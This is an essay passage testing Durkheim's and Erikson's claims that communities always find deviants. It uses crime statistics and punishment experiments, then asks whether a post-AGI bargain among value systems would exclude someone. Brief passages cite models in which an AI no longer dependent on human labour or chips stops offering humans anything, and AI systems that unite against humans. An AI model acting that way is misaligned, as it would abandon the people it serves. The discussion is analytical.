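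Most of these exchanges look less equal when we count the people involved. By 1736 English courts had convicted nobody of witchcraft for more than twenty years, and no one had gone to prison in England for blasphemy since the early 1920s. Parliament abolished these offences after people had stopped caring about them, so there were almost no deviants to replace. Attempted suicide is a better test, because English courts were still convicting several hundred people a year of it in the early 1950s. Those convictions stopped after 1961, and prosecutions for helping a suicide have always been rare, so the related offence did not produce a new group of offenders to replace the old one.

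The law on homosexual acts gives the constancy claim some brief support. In 1967 Parliament legalised private acts between two men over 21 in England and Wales. The criminologist Roy Walmsley later found that prosecutions for indecency between men had tripled by 1971. The police were enforcing the remaining law much more strictly, helped by a change that let magistrates try such cases. Judging from 1971 alone, the country seemed to be keeping up its number of deviants by banning fewer acts and enforcing the remaining bans more strictly. But the effect did not last, and Parliament abolished the remaining offence of gross indecency in 2003.

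The largest additions to the list of crimes in the twentieth century had little to do with these removals. By the 1960s more than half of the people convicted in English courts had committed traffic offences. The spread of cars explains this better than any need for deviants, and a speeding fine, like the Essex fines for early babies, hardly makes anyone a deviant. Drug offences are a much clearer case of deviance. They sent large numbers of people to prison, and in the United States the great increase in drug arrests came just as the police were losing interest in gambling and vagrancy. This is the best candidate for new offences taking the place of old ones, although the drug arrests outlasted and far outnumbered the arrests they might have replaced. American police made about 1.9 million drug arrests in 2006.

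Other additions have more in common, because each punishes an act that hurts somebody. English courts recognised rape within marriage as a crime in 1991, and Parliament legislated against harassment in 1997 and against controlling behaviour between partners in 2015. Blasphemy, witchcraft and private homosexual acts, by contrast, had mainly offended against God or a shared idea of decent life. The pattern resembles Durkheim's own example of insults and slander, and it supports the part of his argument about growing sensitivity. But these offences cannot be placed on a single scale with one moving threshold, because people came to care less about some things and more about others. A husband who forced his wife to have sex became a criminal mainly because women had gained the power to insist on it.

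Whether toleration increased overall therefore depends partly on what one counts. Britain and the United States became much more tolerant of religious opinions and of sex between consenting adults, but less tolerant of domestic violence. About sixty countries still punish homosexual acts, and some governments have become stricter. Uganda, for example, increased its penalties in 2023.

The constancy claim, though, depends more on the number of people than on the kind of conduct, and recent American figures are hard to reconcile with it. From 2012 one state after another legalised recreational marijuana, as Blumstein and Cohen had expected some forty years earlier. The police arrested fewer people for marijuana and for most other offences. The FBI estimated about 14 million arrests of all kinds in 2006 and about 10 million in 2019, before the pandemic disrupted policing, although the population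 had grown by roughly a tenth.

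## Experiments on whom small groups punish

Arrest figures depend on what people do, what the law forbids and how hard the police look, and all three can change together. An experimenter can keep people's conduct the same and change something else, as the American sociologist Pat Lauderdale did in "Deviance and Moral Boundaries" (1976). The study tested Erikson's idea that an insecure community punishes more, even if its deviants behave no worse.

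Lauderdale had small groups discuss the case of a juvenile delinquent. In each group he planted a confederate who disagreed with everyone else and stuck to his position. During the meeting, an outside authority told some groups that they might not be able to continue. The confederates acted the same way throughout, but the threatened groups rejected and stigmatised them more.

The threat only strengthened an existing reaction. The psychologist Stanley Schachter had found in 1951 that groups under no threat also turn against a member who keeps disagreeing. The stronger reaction still supports the boundary claim, because the dissenter had done nothing to cause the threat. In Massachusetts, by contrast, Hutchinson and the Quakers were part of what worried the magistrates.

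However, Lauderdale threatened the groups' survival, whereas Erikson's theory concerns doubt about identity. Members who wanted to go on meeting had a practical reason to turn on the dissenter if they thought he was making them look bad. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter would have to make members doubt what they had in common without threatening the group's future. Because each group had one obvious deviant, the experiment also can't show whether threatened groups find more deviants.

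### A fixed standard or the group's average?

Economists have studied punishment using games in which players contribute to a common fund. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into the fund. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, or 1.6 tokens in total. The contributor lost 0.6 tokens on each one, so a purely selfish player would contribute nothing.

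In half the rounds, the players then saw what each of the others had given and could pay to punish them. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. The first point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. Selfish players would not punish either, since it cost them tokens, but many of these students did. In groups that stayed together for ten rounds, the average contribution in the last round was 18.2 tokens with punishment and 3.2 without.

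The players might have been punishing anyone who gave less than some fixed amount, or anyone who gave less than the others. With a fixed standard, punishment in Durkheim's monastery would end once everyone met it, but a relative standard would rise as the group improved.

Fehr and Gächter estimated how the punishment a player received, *P*, depended on the average contribution of the other three, *A*, and on how far the player fell below that average, *d*. Leaving out their adjustments for the particular round and group, the equation for a player below the average is

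$$P=c+aA+bd$$

A player's contribution is the group average, *A*, minus the player's shortfall, *d*. If punishment depended only on the contribution, the coefficients on *A* and *d* would be equal and opposite, so *a* would be −*b*. If it depended only on the shortfall, *a* would be zero. In the groups that stayed together, *b* was 0.42 and *a* was −0.01, almost exactly what a relative standard implies. A player who gave 12 tokens would receive about three more punishment points in a group that averaged 19 than in a group that averaged 12. Those points would remove 30 per cent of the player's earnings.

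When the players changed groups every round, *b* was 0.24 and *a* was −0.07, so they punished each other somewhat less when the amount itself was higher. Fehr and Gächter suggest that some players were trying to raise the standard, which these groups had never settled.

They also asked 33 other students to rate, from 1 to 7, how angry they would be with someone who gave 2 francs. The average was 5.7 if the other members had given about 16 francs each and 3.8 if they had given about 5, so the same contribution caused less anger in a less generous group. But the anger fell proportionally much less than the shortfall, which went from about 14 francs to about 3, so some of the anger was presumably about giving as little as 2 francs, whatever the others gave.

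In *What norms trigger punishment?*, Carpenter and Matthews (2009) analysed a large sample of experimental data and found that fixed standards often explained punishment better than the group average did. They also showed that researchers should analyse the decision to punish separately from the decision about how much to punish. Fehr and Gächter's equation combines these decisions. The two results would be compatible if, for example, people used a fixed standard to decide who deserved punishment and the shortfall to decide how much. Carpenter and Matthews also found that people seemed to apply different norms to violators outside their own group, much as the Amish do.

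It is not obvious what a fixed standard would be, even in such a simple game. In *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, Reuben and Riedl surveyed people with no stake in the outcome and found that they had definite but conflicting ideas about fair contributions, based on efficiency, equality or equity.

### When nearly everyone gives everything

Groups in which nearly everyone contributes all their tokens come closest to a society of saints. In the last round, 82.5 per cent of the players in Fehr and Gächter's groups that kept the same members gave all 20 tokens. Everybody did so in five of the ten groups, and three more groups averaged over 19. The players had punished each other far more in the early rounds. Throughout the game, they punished much less when someone's contribution was within two tokens of the average, and left most small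 faults unpunished.

Players were still punishing each other in the last round. Given what the players contributed, groups with punishment should have earned about 41 per cent more in that round than groups without it. They earned only about 20 per cent more, which implies that punishments and the cost of imposing them used up roughly 15 per cent of their earnings. Much of this loss probably occurred in the two groups that never came close to full contributions, which averaged 13.5 and 10.5 tokens.

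*Cooperation Under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2004) tested a more drastic penalty, expulsion from the group. Sixteen students started in one group and played fifteen rounds, with ten experimental dollars each per round. After every round except the last, they could vote to expel each other. An expulsion needed votes from at least half the group, and everyone who voted for it paid a small fee. Expelled members played on in a second group with half as much money to invest, and usually earned about a fifth as much as the others.

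| Game | Share of money given in the first round | Later rounds | Average number expelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expulsion | 67% | Fell to 8% | None possible |
| Expulsion, after a game without it | 83% | Rose to about 98% | More than 3 |
| Expulsion, first game | 87% | Mostly 90–94% | More than 2 |
| Expulsion, second game | 95% | Rose to 100% | More than 1 |

Players who had already played one game with expulsion behaved best in the next and expelled fewer people. In rounds 10 to 13 of that second game, everyone still in the main group gave everything they had. In at least three of the four sessions, the players expelled nobody during those rounds, and in one session they expelled nobody in the whole game.

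Their standard had nevertheless become stricter. A player who gave 8 of 10 dollars was more likely to receive votes when the average was 9.5 than when it was 8 or 8.5. The standard therefore rose while fewer people fell below it, as happens in the threshold model when the threshold rises only half as much as conduct improves. This is good evidence for the shifting-threshold claim and against the constancy claim.

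The experiment also suggests that a group can become stricter without the stronger moral feelings on which Durkheim based his argument. Contributions collapsed in the fifteenth round, when nobody could vote. The players had given so much mainly because they feared expulsion, and had apparently not come to care more about the common fund. They still became stricter, presumably because they compared each contribution with the others. Durkheim's conclusion may therefore apply to more societies than his argument covers, including those where people behave better because they expect to be caught if they don't.

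The lack of conflict among the players who gave everything is weak evidence about Durkheim's society of saints. Nobody could give more than ten dollars, and players could judge each other only by their contributions. They couldn't object to how cheerfully someone gave or whether he boasted about it afterwards. In a monastery where nobody steals any more, the monks can still find fault with smaller things, such as each other's singing.

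Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, studied what people do when clear cases become rare but doubtful ones remain. Participants looked at a series of dots, ranging from blue to purple, and said whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, they began to call purple dots blue. In other experiments, when threatening faces or unethical requests became rare, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening and innocent requests as unethical. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist it. This supports the shifting-threshold claim, and moral feeling can't be the whole cause, since the effect also occurred with coloured dots. But the participants were only classifying things, and a wider category can still contain fewer cases than before. Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence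 in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite earlier research in which some people, particularly older adults, did not show the effect. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, points out that people searching for rare targets usually become more likely to miss them, which is close to the opposite result. In March 2026 a researcher commented on FORRT's page of replication requests that he had reproduced the first experiment. The page still included a request to repeat the work with new data.

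### Members who give too much

Groups that judge people by comparison may also object to their best members. Parks and Stone (2010), in *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group*, found this by accident while studying how groups treat people who abuse a common fund. According to Live Science's *Moochers and Do-Gooders Both Shunned, Study Finds*, each of the 104 students believed they were playing with four other people, but a computer controlled all four. Three made moderate choices, while the fourth was usually more extreme. Players could put points into a bank, where the experimenters doubled them, and then take up to a quarter of the total. The points counted towards a lottery for meal coupons.

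The students wanted to expel a member who gave little and took a lot. They were equally keen to expel one who gave a lot and took little, but were indifferent to members who took about as much as they gave. In two further experiments, Parks and Stone got the same result and ruled out the explanation that the generous member seemed confused or unpredictable. They then asked another set of students for their reasons. Nearly two-thirds of the answers amounted to a complaint that the generous member made everybody else look bad. About a third said he was too different from the rest of the group. A few students suspected that he was planning to take more later.

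Durkheim argued that a society too strict to have criminals would also suppress its idealists. These students had not suppressed any criminals, but they still wanted to get rid of an idealist who was improving their chances of getting a free lunch.

The students only had to say whom they wanted to leave, which cost them nothing. People treat generous members better when rejecting them costs money. Fehr and Gächter's players punished above-average givers much less than below-average ones, and how far above the average someone gave made no clear difference to the punishment. In the expulsion game, every player the group expelled was the lowest or next-to-lowest contributor. Most people apparently put up with looking bad next to a generous member when expelling him would mean losing the real money he contributes.

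Some people will give up something of their own to punish generosity. Newswise's *Big Givers Get Punished for Being Nonconformists, Baylor Study Shows* describes an experiment by the sociologists Kyle Irwin and Christine Horne with 310 participants. Each could give up one point to take three from the group member who had contributed most. Kraft's *Generosity Can Breed Contempt* reports that they did so gladly. But offering participants the chance to punish the biggest giver may have suggested to them that this person deserved it.

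People can also use punishment to enforce conduct that harms the whole group. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) changed the game so that every contribution cost both the giver and the group money. Players still contributed more when others could punish them. So a group can punish conduct that isn't bad for it, even when the harm from the enforced conduct is easy to calculate. If people mind any large difference from the average, a monastery could have deviants at both ends, with an exceptionally humble monk causing as much trouble as a lazy one.

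### A simulation in which defectors help the punishers

Erikson suspected that deviants help a community survive. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, built a computer model in which deviants do something similar, though they benefit only some of the other players. Players on a grid each play a common-fund game with four neighbours, and they tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Cooperators contribute but never punish, and defectors do neither. Moralists contribute and punish those who don't. Immoralists also punish those who don't contribute, but contribute nothing themselves.

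A moralist earns

$$P_M=P_C-\gamma\,\frac{N_D+N_I}{k}$$

where *P*_C is what a cooperator with the same neighbours would earn, *N*_D and *N*_I are the numbers of defectors and immoralists among the *k* neighbours, and γ is the cost of punishing. Moralists therefore never earn more than cooperators in the same position. If everyone in the population can meet everyone else, players give up punishing and leave it to others. Once the moralists have gone, nothing protects the cooperators, and the defectors win.

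On the grid, players of the same type form clusters, so cooperators and moralists seldom compete directly. Both compete mainly with the defectors at the edges of their clusters, and moralists do better because they can fine defectors. In one run, a contribution of 1 earned its giver back only 0.88, so a defector gained 0.12 by keeping it. Four moralist neighbours would together fine him 0.10, which takes away most of the gain, but cooperators would not fine him. Defectors replaced the cooperators, and moralists then replaced most of the defectors. By step 2,000, no cooperators were left, and a large majority of the players were moralists.

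In the model, defectors disappear if fines are high enough. Moralists and cooperators then earn the same, because there is nobody to punish. The moralists still win eventually, because by then they are the majority, but it takes them an extremely long time. When Helbing and colleagues let players occasionally switch strategy at random, a few defectors kept appearing and the moralists won much faster.

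The defectors in this model help moralists compete with cooperators, who benefit from the punishment without giving up earnings to punish. But the population as a whole would earn more if everyone contributed. Dentler and Erikson had proposed that real groups tend to keep their deviants, but the moralists in the model don't do this, and they don't look for new offences either. When everyone contributes, the moralists have nobody to punish, so the model allows the society without crime that Durkheim thought impossible.

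The simulation is more helpful in explaining something Durkheim left open, which is why people as well behaved as his monks would have a habit of punishing. In the model, they could have acquired the habit earlier, when there were still defectors to punish. But this explanation holds only if people interact mostly with their neighbours. In large groups where everyone interacts with everyone else, Helbing and colleagues expect everyone to defect unless something else, such as concern for reputation, supports cooperation.

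### Strangers who go home after two hours

Fehr and Gächter's sessions lasted about two hours, and the computer changed the order in which it displayed players' contributions each round so that nobody could build a reputation. A player could punish a stingy contribution but could not learn that a particular person was always stingy. Erikson holds that deviance is largely a matter of other people coming to see someone that way, which the design of these games prevented. In the expulsion game, letters identified the players, so they could follow each other from round to round, but nobody knew which people in the room the group had expelled.

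Even a short shared history changed people's behaviour. In the last round with punishment, players whose groups had stayed together gave 18.2 tokens on average, while those who had changed groups every round gave 12.3, although both then faced the same incentives. Decades together would probably change behaviour much more, but it's hard to say in which direction. The nuns of Montivilliers overlooked each other's faults, while other communities remember every offence and become harsher. Players who will never knowingly meet again have little reason to do either.

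An experimenter also decides beforehand what people can punish and how. The players in these games could not make a new rule, apologise for breaking an old one or take control of the punishments for their own benefit. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on the conflict theorists' question of who decides what counts as deviance.

The constancy claim is even harder to test in a laboratory, because Erikson explains it by the need of courts and hospitals to keep busy. In the expulsion game, the number of people expelled fell from one game to the next within about an hour and a half, but nobody's job there depended on expelling people.

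## Would a settlement among value systems after advanced AI always exclude someone?

Some philosophers think artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do) could make humanity rich enough to settle other galaxies, and that people with rival ideas of a good future would then bargain over who gets what. Unlike players in a laboratory game, the bargainers would have to decide for themselves what they may punish. Most of them might find one idea abhorrent and refuse its supporters a share. If communities always find somebody to treat as deviant, the bargainers might then exclude the supporters of whichever remaining idea they found worst.

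### Trade between people who disagree about morality

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she worries about animals, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat, and both think the world is better for it. Direct opponents can also trade. If a supporter and an opponent of gun control each plan to give $1,000 to rival campaigns, they can both give the money to Oxfam instead of cancelling each other out.

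Ord compares each possible deal with what would happen without one. The two sides can agree to any deal they both prefer to that outcome, and neither has to approve of the other's morals. His scheme therefore has no test of which values are acceptable, but it does require each side to have something the other wants.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, applies the idea to the far future. They doubt that most people will ever agree on the correct morality and act on it, and they are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant world much like the one they know, while a minority want as much happiness in the universe as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

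According to Ord, trust is the main practical obstacle to moral trade. If Paul gives up meat as his side of a trade with Victoria, she has to believe that he is keeping to his diet and that he would not have given up meat anyway. Forethought's essay suggests that superintelligent AI could guarantee that contracts are kept and make negotiations take very little effort. That would resolve Victoria's first worry, but no contract can show what Paul would otherwise have done.

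The essay is less hopeful about groups that each want as many resources as possible. Two groups that care above all about worship, but worship different gods, have little to offer each other, and either would do better to trade with an environmentalist. The essay calls this a "narcissism of small differences". It resembles Durkheim's monastery, except that the worshippers can conflict without being scandalised by each other, because they want the same resources for incompatible purposes.

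Neither Ord's article nor Forethought's essay mentions Durkheim or Erikson. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) cites both, but in discussing AI agents that break rules. Nobody seems to have applied either sociologist's claims to how value systems might share the future, so the implications have to be inferred.

### Losing a share without a verdict

The holders of a value system can end up with nothing simply because they are weak. In the standard theory of bargaining, which the mathematician John Nash began, the outcome depends on what each side would have without an agreement and on how much bargaining power it has. If two sides divide a resource of size 1, the first side's share *x* is the one that maximises

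$$(x-d_1)^{w}\,(1-x-d_2)^{1-w}$$

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what the two sides would have without a deal, and *w* is the first side's bargaining power on a scale from 0 to 1. The answer is

$$x=d_1+w\,(1-d_1-d_2)$$

so each side keeps what it could have had anyway and takes a part of the gain in proportion to its power. Suppose the sides would have 0.3 and 0.5 without a deal and are equally powerful. The first then gets 0.4. If it would have had nothing, and its power is only 0.01, it gets half of one per cent. Neither calculation takes any account of whether its values are good.

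*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies this theory to humans and AI systems. In its model, humans have influence over an AI because they supply it with labour and computer chips and can harm it. An AI that could get its own chips and that humans could not harm would have little reason to offer them anything.

Losing a share this way is not deviance in Erikson's sense, because it doesn't require anyone to find the losers dangerous or even irritating. If some values ended up with no share, that would be poor evidence for the constancy claim, unless the winners had withheld a share because of what those values were.

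People can also suffer for their values without losing their share. Forethought's essay warns that under majority rule, the majority could ban activities it cares little about but a minority prizes. The minority would still own its galaxies but could not use them for those activities.

Such bans might be better than exclusion if they are used sparingly. A settlement could forbid torture everywhere and still give a share to people who admire cruelty, much as the Dominicans punished a long list of faults and expelled almost nobody. The settlement would then treat some conduct as crime, as the universality claim predicts, without excluding anyone. The others would probably give up little by being generous. The same essay points out that some views are easily satisfied, and that a tiny fraction of all resources could give the people who hold them a nearly ideal future.

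Bans would not solve every case, though. If someone values only other people's suffering, a share he isn't allowed to use to cause it is worthless to him, and the others have in effect excluded him. If such views exist, any settlement that most people could accept will exclude at least one of them.

The bargainers would have a more practical reason to exclude anyone who makes threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Forethought argues in its essay that even a few threats, if carried out, could destroy most of the future's value, at least on views that count bad things more heavily than good ones. Forethought is not confident that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats. If they did, the system could exclude people for what they had done, whatever their values.

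### What might carry over from smaller communities

AI could make detection and enforcement so cheap that the limited capacity of courts and prisons, on which Erikson relied, would hardly matter. An automated court would have no staff whose salaries depended on a supply of new deviants, though the company that sold it might still need one. If AI removed both the upper limit set by capacity and the lower limit set by the need to keep courts open, Erikson's argument from capacity would not predict how many value systems a settlement would exclude.

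Relative standards seem more likely to survive, because they depend on how people judge, not on what enforcement costs. Players in the common-fund games punished each other largely for contributing less than the rest of the group, and their standards rose as the group contributed more. An AI judge could apply the same written test for centuries without becoming stricter. But the people who wrote the test could still change it, and they would be comparing the remaining value systems with each other.

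Advanced AI could also cause a boundary crisis, since it would raise the question of who counts as "us". A comment in *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, an online exchange about Forethought's essays, describes two possible sides. People with a "humanity forever" view think a great future must have recognisably human values. Others hope for a "worthy successor", perhaps an AI, that would be radically different. Both want to prevent an obvious catastrophe, but they might disagree profoundly about what should come next. Erikson would expect dissenters to be treated most harshly soon after the upheaval, which could easily be when negotiations took place.

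But a community can have a boundary crisis only if it has a shared identity to doubt. Massachusetts had one, but parties that merely trade with each other may not. Forethought's essay gives reasons to expect people to grow further apart after AGI. Some might stay as they are while others enhance their bodies or move their minds into computers, and all of them might take advice from different AI systems. The essay compares moral reflection to people walking from one spot in different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but not after a hundred miles. If the essay is right, there might eventually be thousands of communities, each with its own boundary and little interest in policing the others.

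People who risk exclusion can also change their values. In 1890, after strong pressure from the United States government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice, according to Forethought's essay. An exclusion rule might similarly lead people to change their values, leaving fewer values to exclude. It might also lead people to hide their values until they have secured their shares.

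### Ten invented value systems

An example with invented numbers can show when exclusion would stop. Suppose ten value systems are candidates for a share, and the parties have somehow agreed on a score from 0 to 10 for how acceptable each one is. The scores are 1, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9. After each round of exclusions, the parties apply the same rule to the systems that remain.

| Exclusion rule | Systems that lose their share | Where it stops |
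|---|---|---|
| Anything below 3 | The 1 | After one round, with nine left |
| Anything more than 1.5 standard deviations below the current average | The 1, then the 4 | After two rounds, with eight left |
| Anything more than 1 standard deviation below the current average | The 1, then the 4, then both 5s, then both 6s | After four rounds, with four left |
| Anything below the current average | Everything except the 9 | After three rounds, with one left |
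| The lowest in each round, with a draw to settle ties | Everything except the 9 | After nine rounds, with one left |

Under the rule of 1.5 standard deviations, the line starts at 2.6 and excludes only the value system with a score of 1. Without that score, the average is higher and the scores are closer together, so the line rises to 4.10 and excludes the system with a score of 4. In the next round the line rises to 4.65, which is below both 5s, and exclusion stops. The system with a score of 4 was acceptable until the worst one had gone, as the shifting-threshold claim would predict. But its exclusion depends on which of two common formulas for the standard deviation is used. With the other formula, the second line would be at 3.96 and the system would keep its share.

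A relative standard therefore does not have to exclude forever. A strict one can come very close, since a ban on everything below average leaves only the system that scored 9. But if all ten systems scored 9, none of the relative standards would exclude any of them. Only the last rule, which sets a quota, would still remove one system in every round. A settlement among a fixed group is certain to always exclude someone only if it has such a quota, which Durkheim never assumed.

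The example also assumes that no new value systems appear. If people instead keep developing new values, and each generation's scores form a new bell curve, the rule of 1.5 standard deviations excludes about 7 per cent of each generation, however high the average and however similar the scores. The share stays constant, as the constancy claim says, without any quota or idle courts. A fixed floor of 3 would not keep the share constant. With the average and spread of the original ten scores, it would exclude about 9 per cent of a bell curve, or about 26 per cent if the spread doubled. If values drift as far apart as Forethought's walkers, even a fixed floor could exclude more and more people.

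This assumes that the parties agree on the scores and don't consider whether they will be expelled next. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin assumed instead that any group with more than half the power can expel the rest, that nobody can make a binding promise to stop there, and that everyone foresees this. If two parties are nearly equal in power, the slightly stronger one expels the other. With three such parties, any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would be expelled next and so refuses to help. Three is therefore stable, and four, five or six parties will shrink to three. Seven is also stable, because expelling anyone would take at least four parties, and some of those four would then be expelled. By this reasoning, ten parties would expel three and stop at seven, regardless of their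 values.

Unbreakable contracts would change the result, though not necessarily for the better. All ten parties could promise never to expel anyone. But six of them could instead promise to protect each other and then safely expel the other four, which they wouldn't dare do if they couldn't trust each other.

### Distrust that spreads

In *An even deeper atheism* (January 2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a line of thought that could leave a person unwilling to share the future with anybody. It starts from the argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on the dangers of AI, that human values are fragile. For instance, a very powerful AI with almost all of our values but not our dislike of boredom might fill the universe with one pleasant experience repeated forever. Yudkowsky thinks that future would be worth almost nothing.

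The reasoning is that goals which agree in everyday life can diverge when someone pursues them to extremes. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines around San Francisco. Several lines share track through the middle of the network, so a passenger travelling within that stretch can take any of them, but they end in towns on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity, but they might want to do completely different things with a galaxy.

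Carlsmith points out that this argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be content with the endless bliss that Yudkowsky considers worthless. Two people who both want to fill the universe with perfect pleasure might define it slightly differently, and each would then regard the other's galaxies as wasted. Someone who took the argument seriously enough would end up trusting only his present self, because his future self might read a book or fall in love and come to want something else.

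This is the closest the writing on AI comes to Durkheim's monastery, since tiny differences become intolerable in both. But the monks mind small faults because their moral feelings have grown stronger, while Carlsmith's imaginary sceptic minds small differences in values because unlimited power would turn them into enormous differences in results. The sceptic's reason is closer to Tarde's view of small faults as warnings. If this explanation is right, people should become more tolerant of each other's values when nobody has enough power to impose their own on everyone.

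Carlsmith draws much the same conclusion. He doesn't share the sceptic's distrust, and he thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that cared only about making paperclips, the usual example of a worthless goal. In his view, much of the trouble comes from imagining any single agent as dictator of the universe. People have never had identical values, and they have lived together partly because laws, rivals and limited power restrained each of them. But he warns that a balance of power among AI systems would not help humans much if all the systems were indifferent to them and humans had nothing to offer.

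A reader commenting on the essay objected that the sceptic's argument would also make ordinary population growth a disaster, because each new person has slightly different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet few people would think themselves better off on an Earth with 800 million inhabitants than on one with 8 billion. The objection is a good one as long as newcomers work and trade with the people already there. It is less reassuring if the newcomers don't need anyone else, and the reader accepted that AI systems that were warlike or that united against humans would be different.

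### Fixing the rule in advance

The threshold for exclusion can rise when the remaining parties keep comparing each other, so the bargainers might want to agree at the start on a test that nobody may change. In the example, the value system with a score of 4 would have good reason to insist on the floor of 3. So would anyone unsure how acceptable his values would look to others after a century of reflection. A fixed rule would also remove one motive for persecution, because nobody could gain a larger share by having a neighbour declared abhorrent.

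The danger is that the first rule may be wrong. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI would make it possible to preserve almost any set of values in detail, and to build institutions that pursued them for millions or even trillions of years. Human institutions drift partly because their members die and their successors read the rules differently. An institution run by AI could keep exact copies of its founding members and consult them whenever a question arose.

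Past exclusion rules give little reason to trust a permanent one. In 1658 the Massachusetts General Court would have excluded Quakers for good. Three centuries later, English law still treated sex between men as a crime, and Parliament has since abolished that offence along with many others. One of the Salem judges accepted blame five years after the trials, but under a permanent rule his regret would have changed nothing. A permanent rule could also be too generous, since nobody could take back a share the founders gave to people whose values turned out to be monstrous.

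The best time to set the rule is also unclear. According to Forethought's essay, the same bargaining procedure can give very different results at different times. Many people today could get most of what they want from a fairly modest share of resources, because they mainly want things they can have enough of. Once they are very rich, they may only have unmet wants for things where more is always better, such as extra galaxies, which would make it much harder to satisfy everyone. An early settlement might therefore leave room for more value systems, but the people who made it would have had less time to discover their mistakes.

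One compromise would let later generations admit value systems but never expel them. The founders could set aside some resources so that an excluded group had something to come back to, as Benedict's monks did. This would prevent gradual exclusion and let later generations correct unjust exclusions, but not a rule that had been too generous. It would also encourage fraud. Ord notes that moral trade might tempt a man who cares nothing for animals to start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. Similarly, if every new value system could claim a share, people would have a reason to invent some. The settlement would then need a test of which new values were genuine, and officials could also become stricter in applying it.

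### Separate communities and the right to leave

People who can't agree on one set of rules can live apart. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a framework in which people form whatever communities they like and anyone may leave. A community can be as strict as its members wish, provided it does not force people to stay or impose its way of life on others. The division of galaxies in Forethought's essay would be an enormous version of this.

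Durkheim could then be right about each community even if the settlement as a whole excluded nobody. Every community might go on finding deviants, and might become stricter as its dissatisfied members left and the rest grew more alike. But the people it expelled could join another community or start one, as Hutchinson did when she left Boston for Rhode Island.

A right to leave is of little use to someone who owns nothing and has no community willing to accept him, so people who leave must be able to take some resources with them. Galaxies might also fill up, or the first settlers might claim all of them. A new community could then get a share only if somebody gave one up.

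Distance will not satisfy people whose values concern what happens everywhere. If Victoria cares about animals, their suffering in another galaxy is as bad to her as their suffering next door. Ord acknowledges that a trade can make the world worse by the values of people who had no part in it, though he thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part. Victoria could make another moral trade by paying distant communities to treat their animals better. But she would have to accept any practices they refused to change, and if she tried to stop them by force, enforcing the framework would mean stopping her.

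Nozick's framework suits people who want to live by their own ideals and people who hope to persuade others to join them. He saw that it could not satisfy what he called imperialistic utopians, who would force everybody into a single kind of community. They could still have a community and a share of their own, but the framework would deny them control over other people. There is no reason for this ban on controlling others to become stricter as the number of imperialistic utopians falls, and if there were none, the framework would not have to deny anyone anything.

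The framework's hardest cases are those who never chose their community and may be unable to leave it. Nozick admitted that children raise difficult questions. AI could raise harder ones, because people may be able to design conscious digital beings that never complain. Forethought's essay describes beings that willingly serve others and enjoy it, and suggests that their servitude might still be bad. A right to leave would not protect them, since they would never want to use it. Somebody from outside would have to inspect each community and decide which ways of making and treating such beings to forbid. An inspector with this power could also enforce other standards, and the communities would need a way to stop that.
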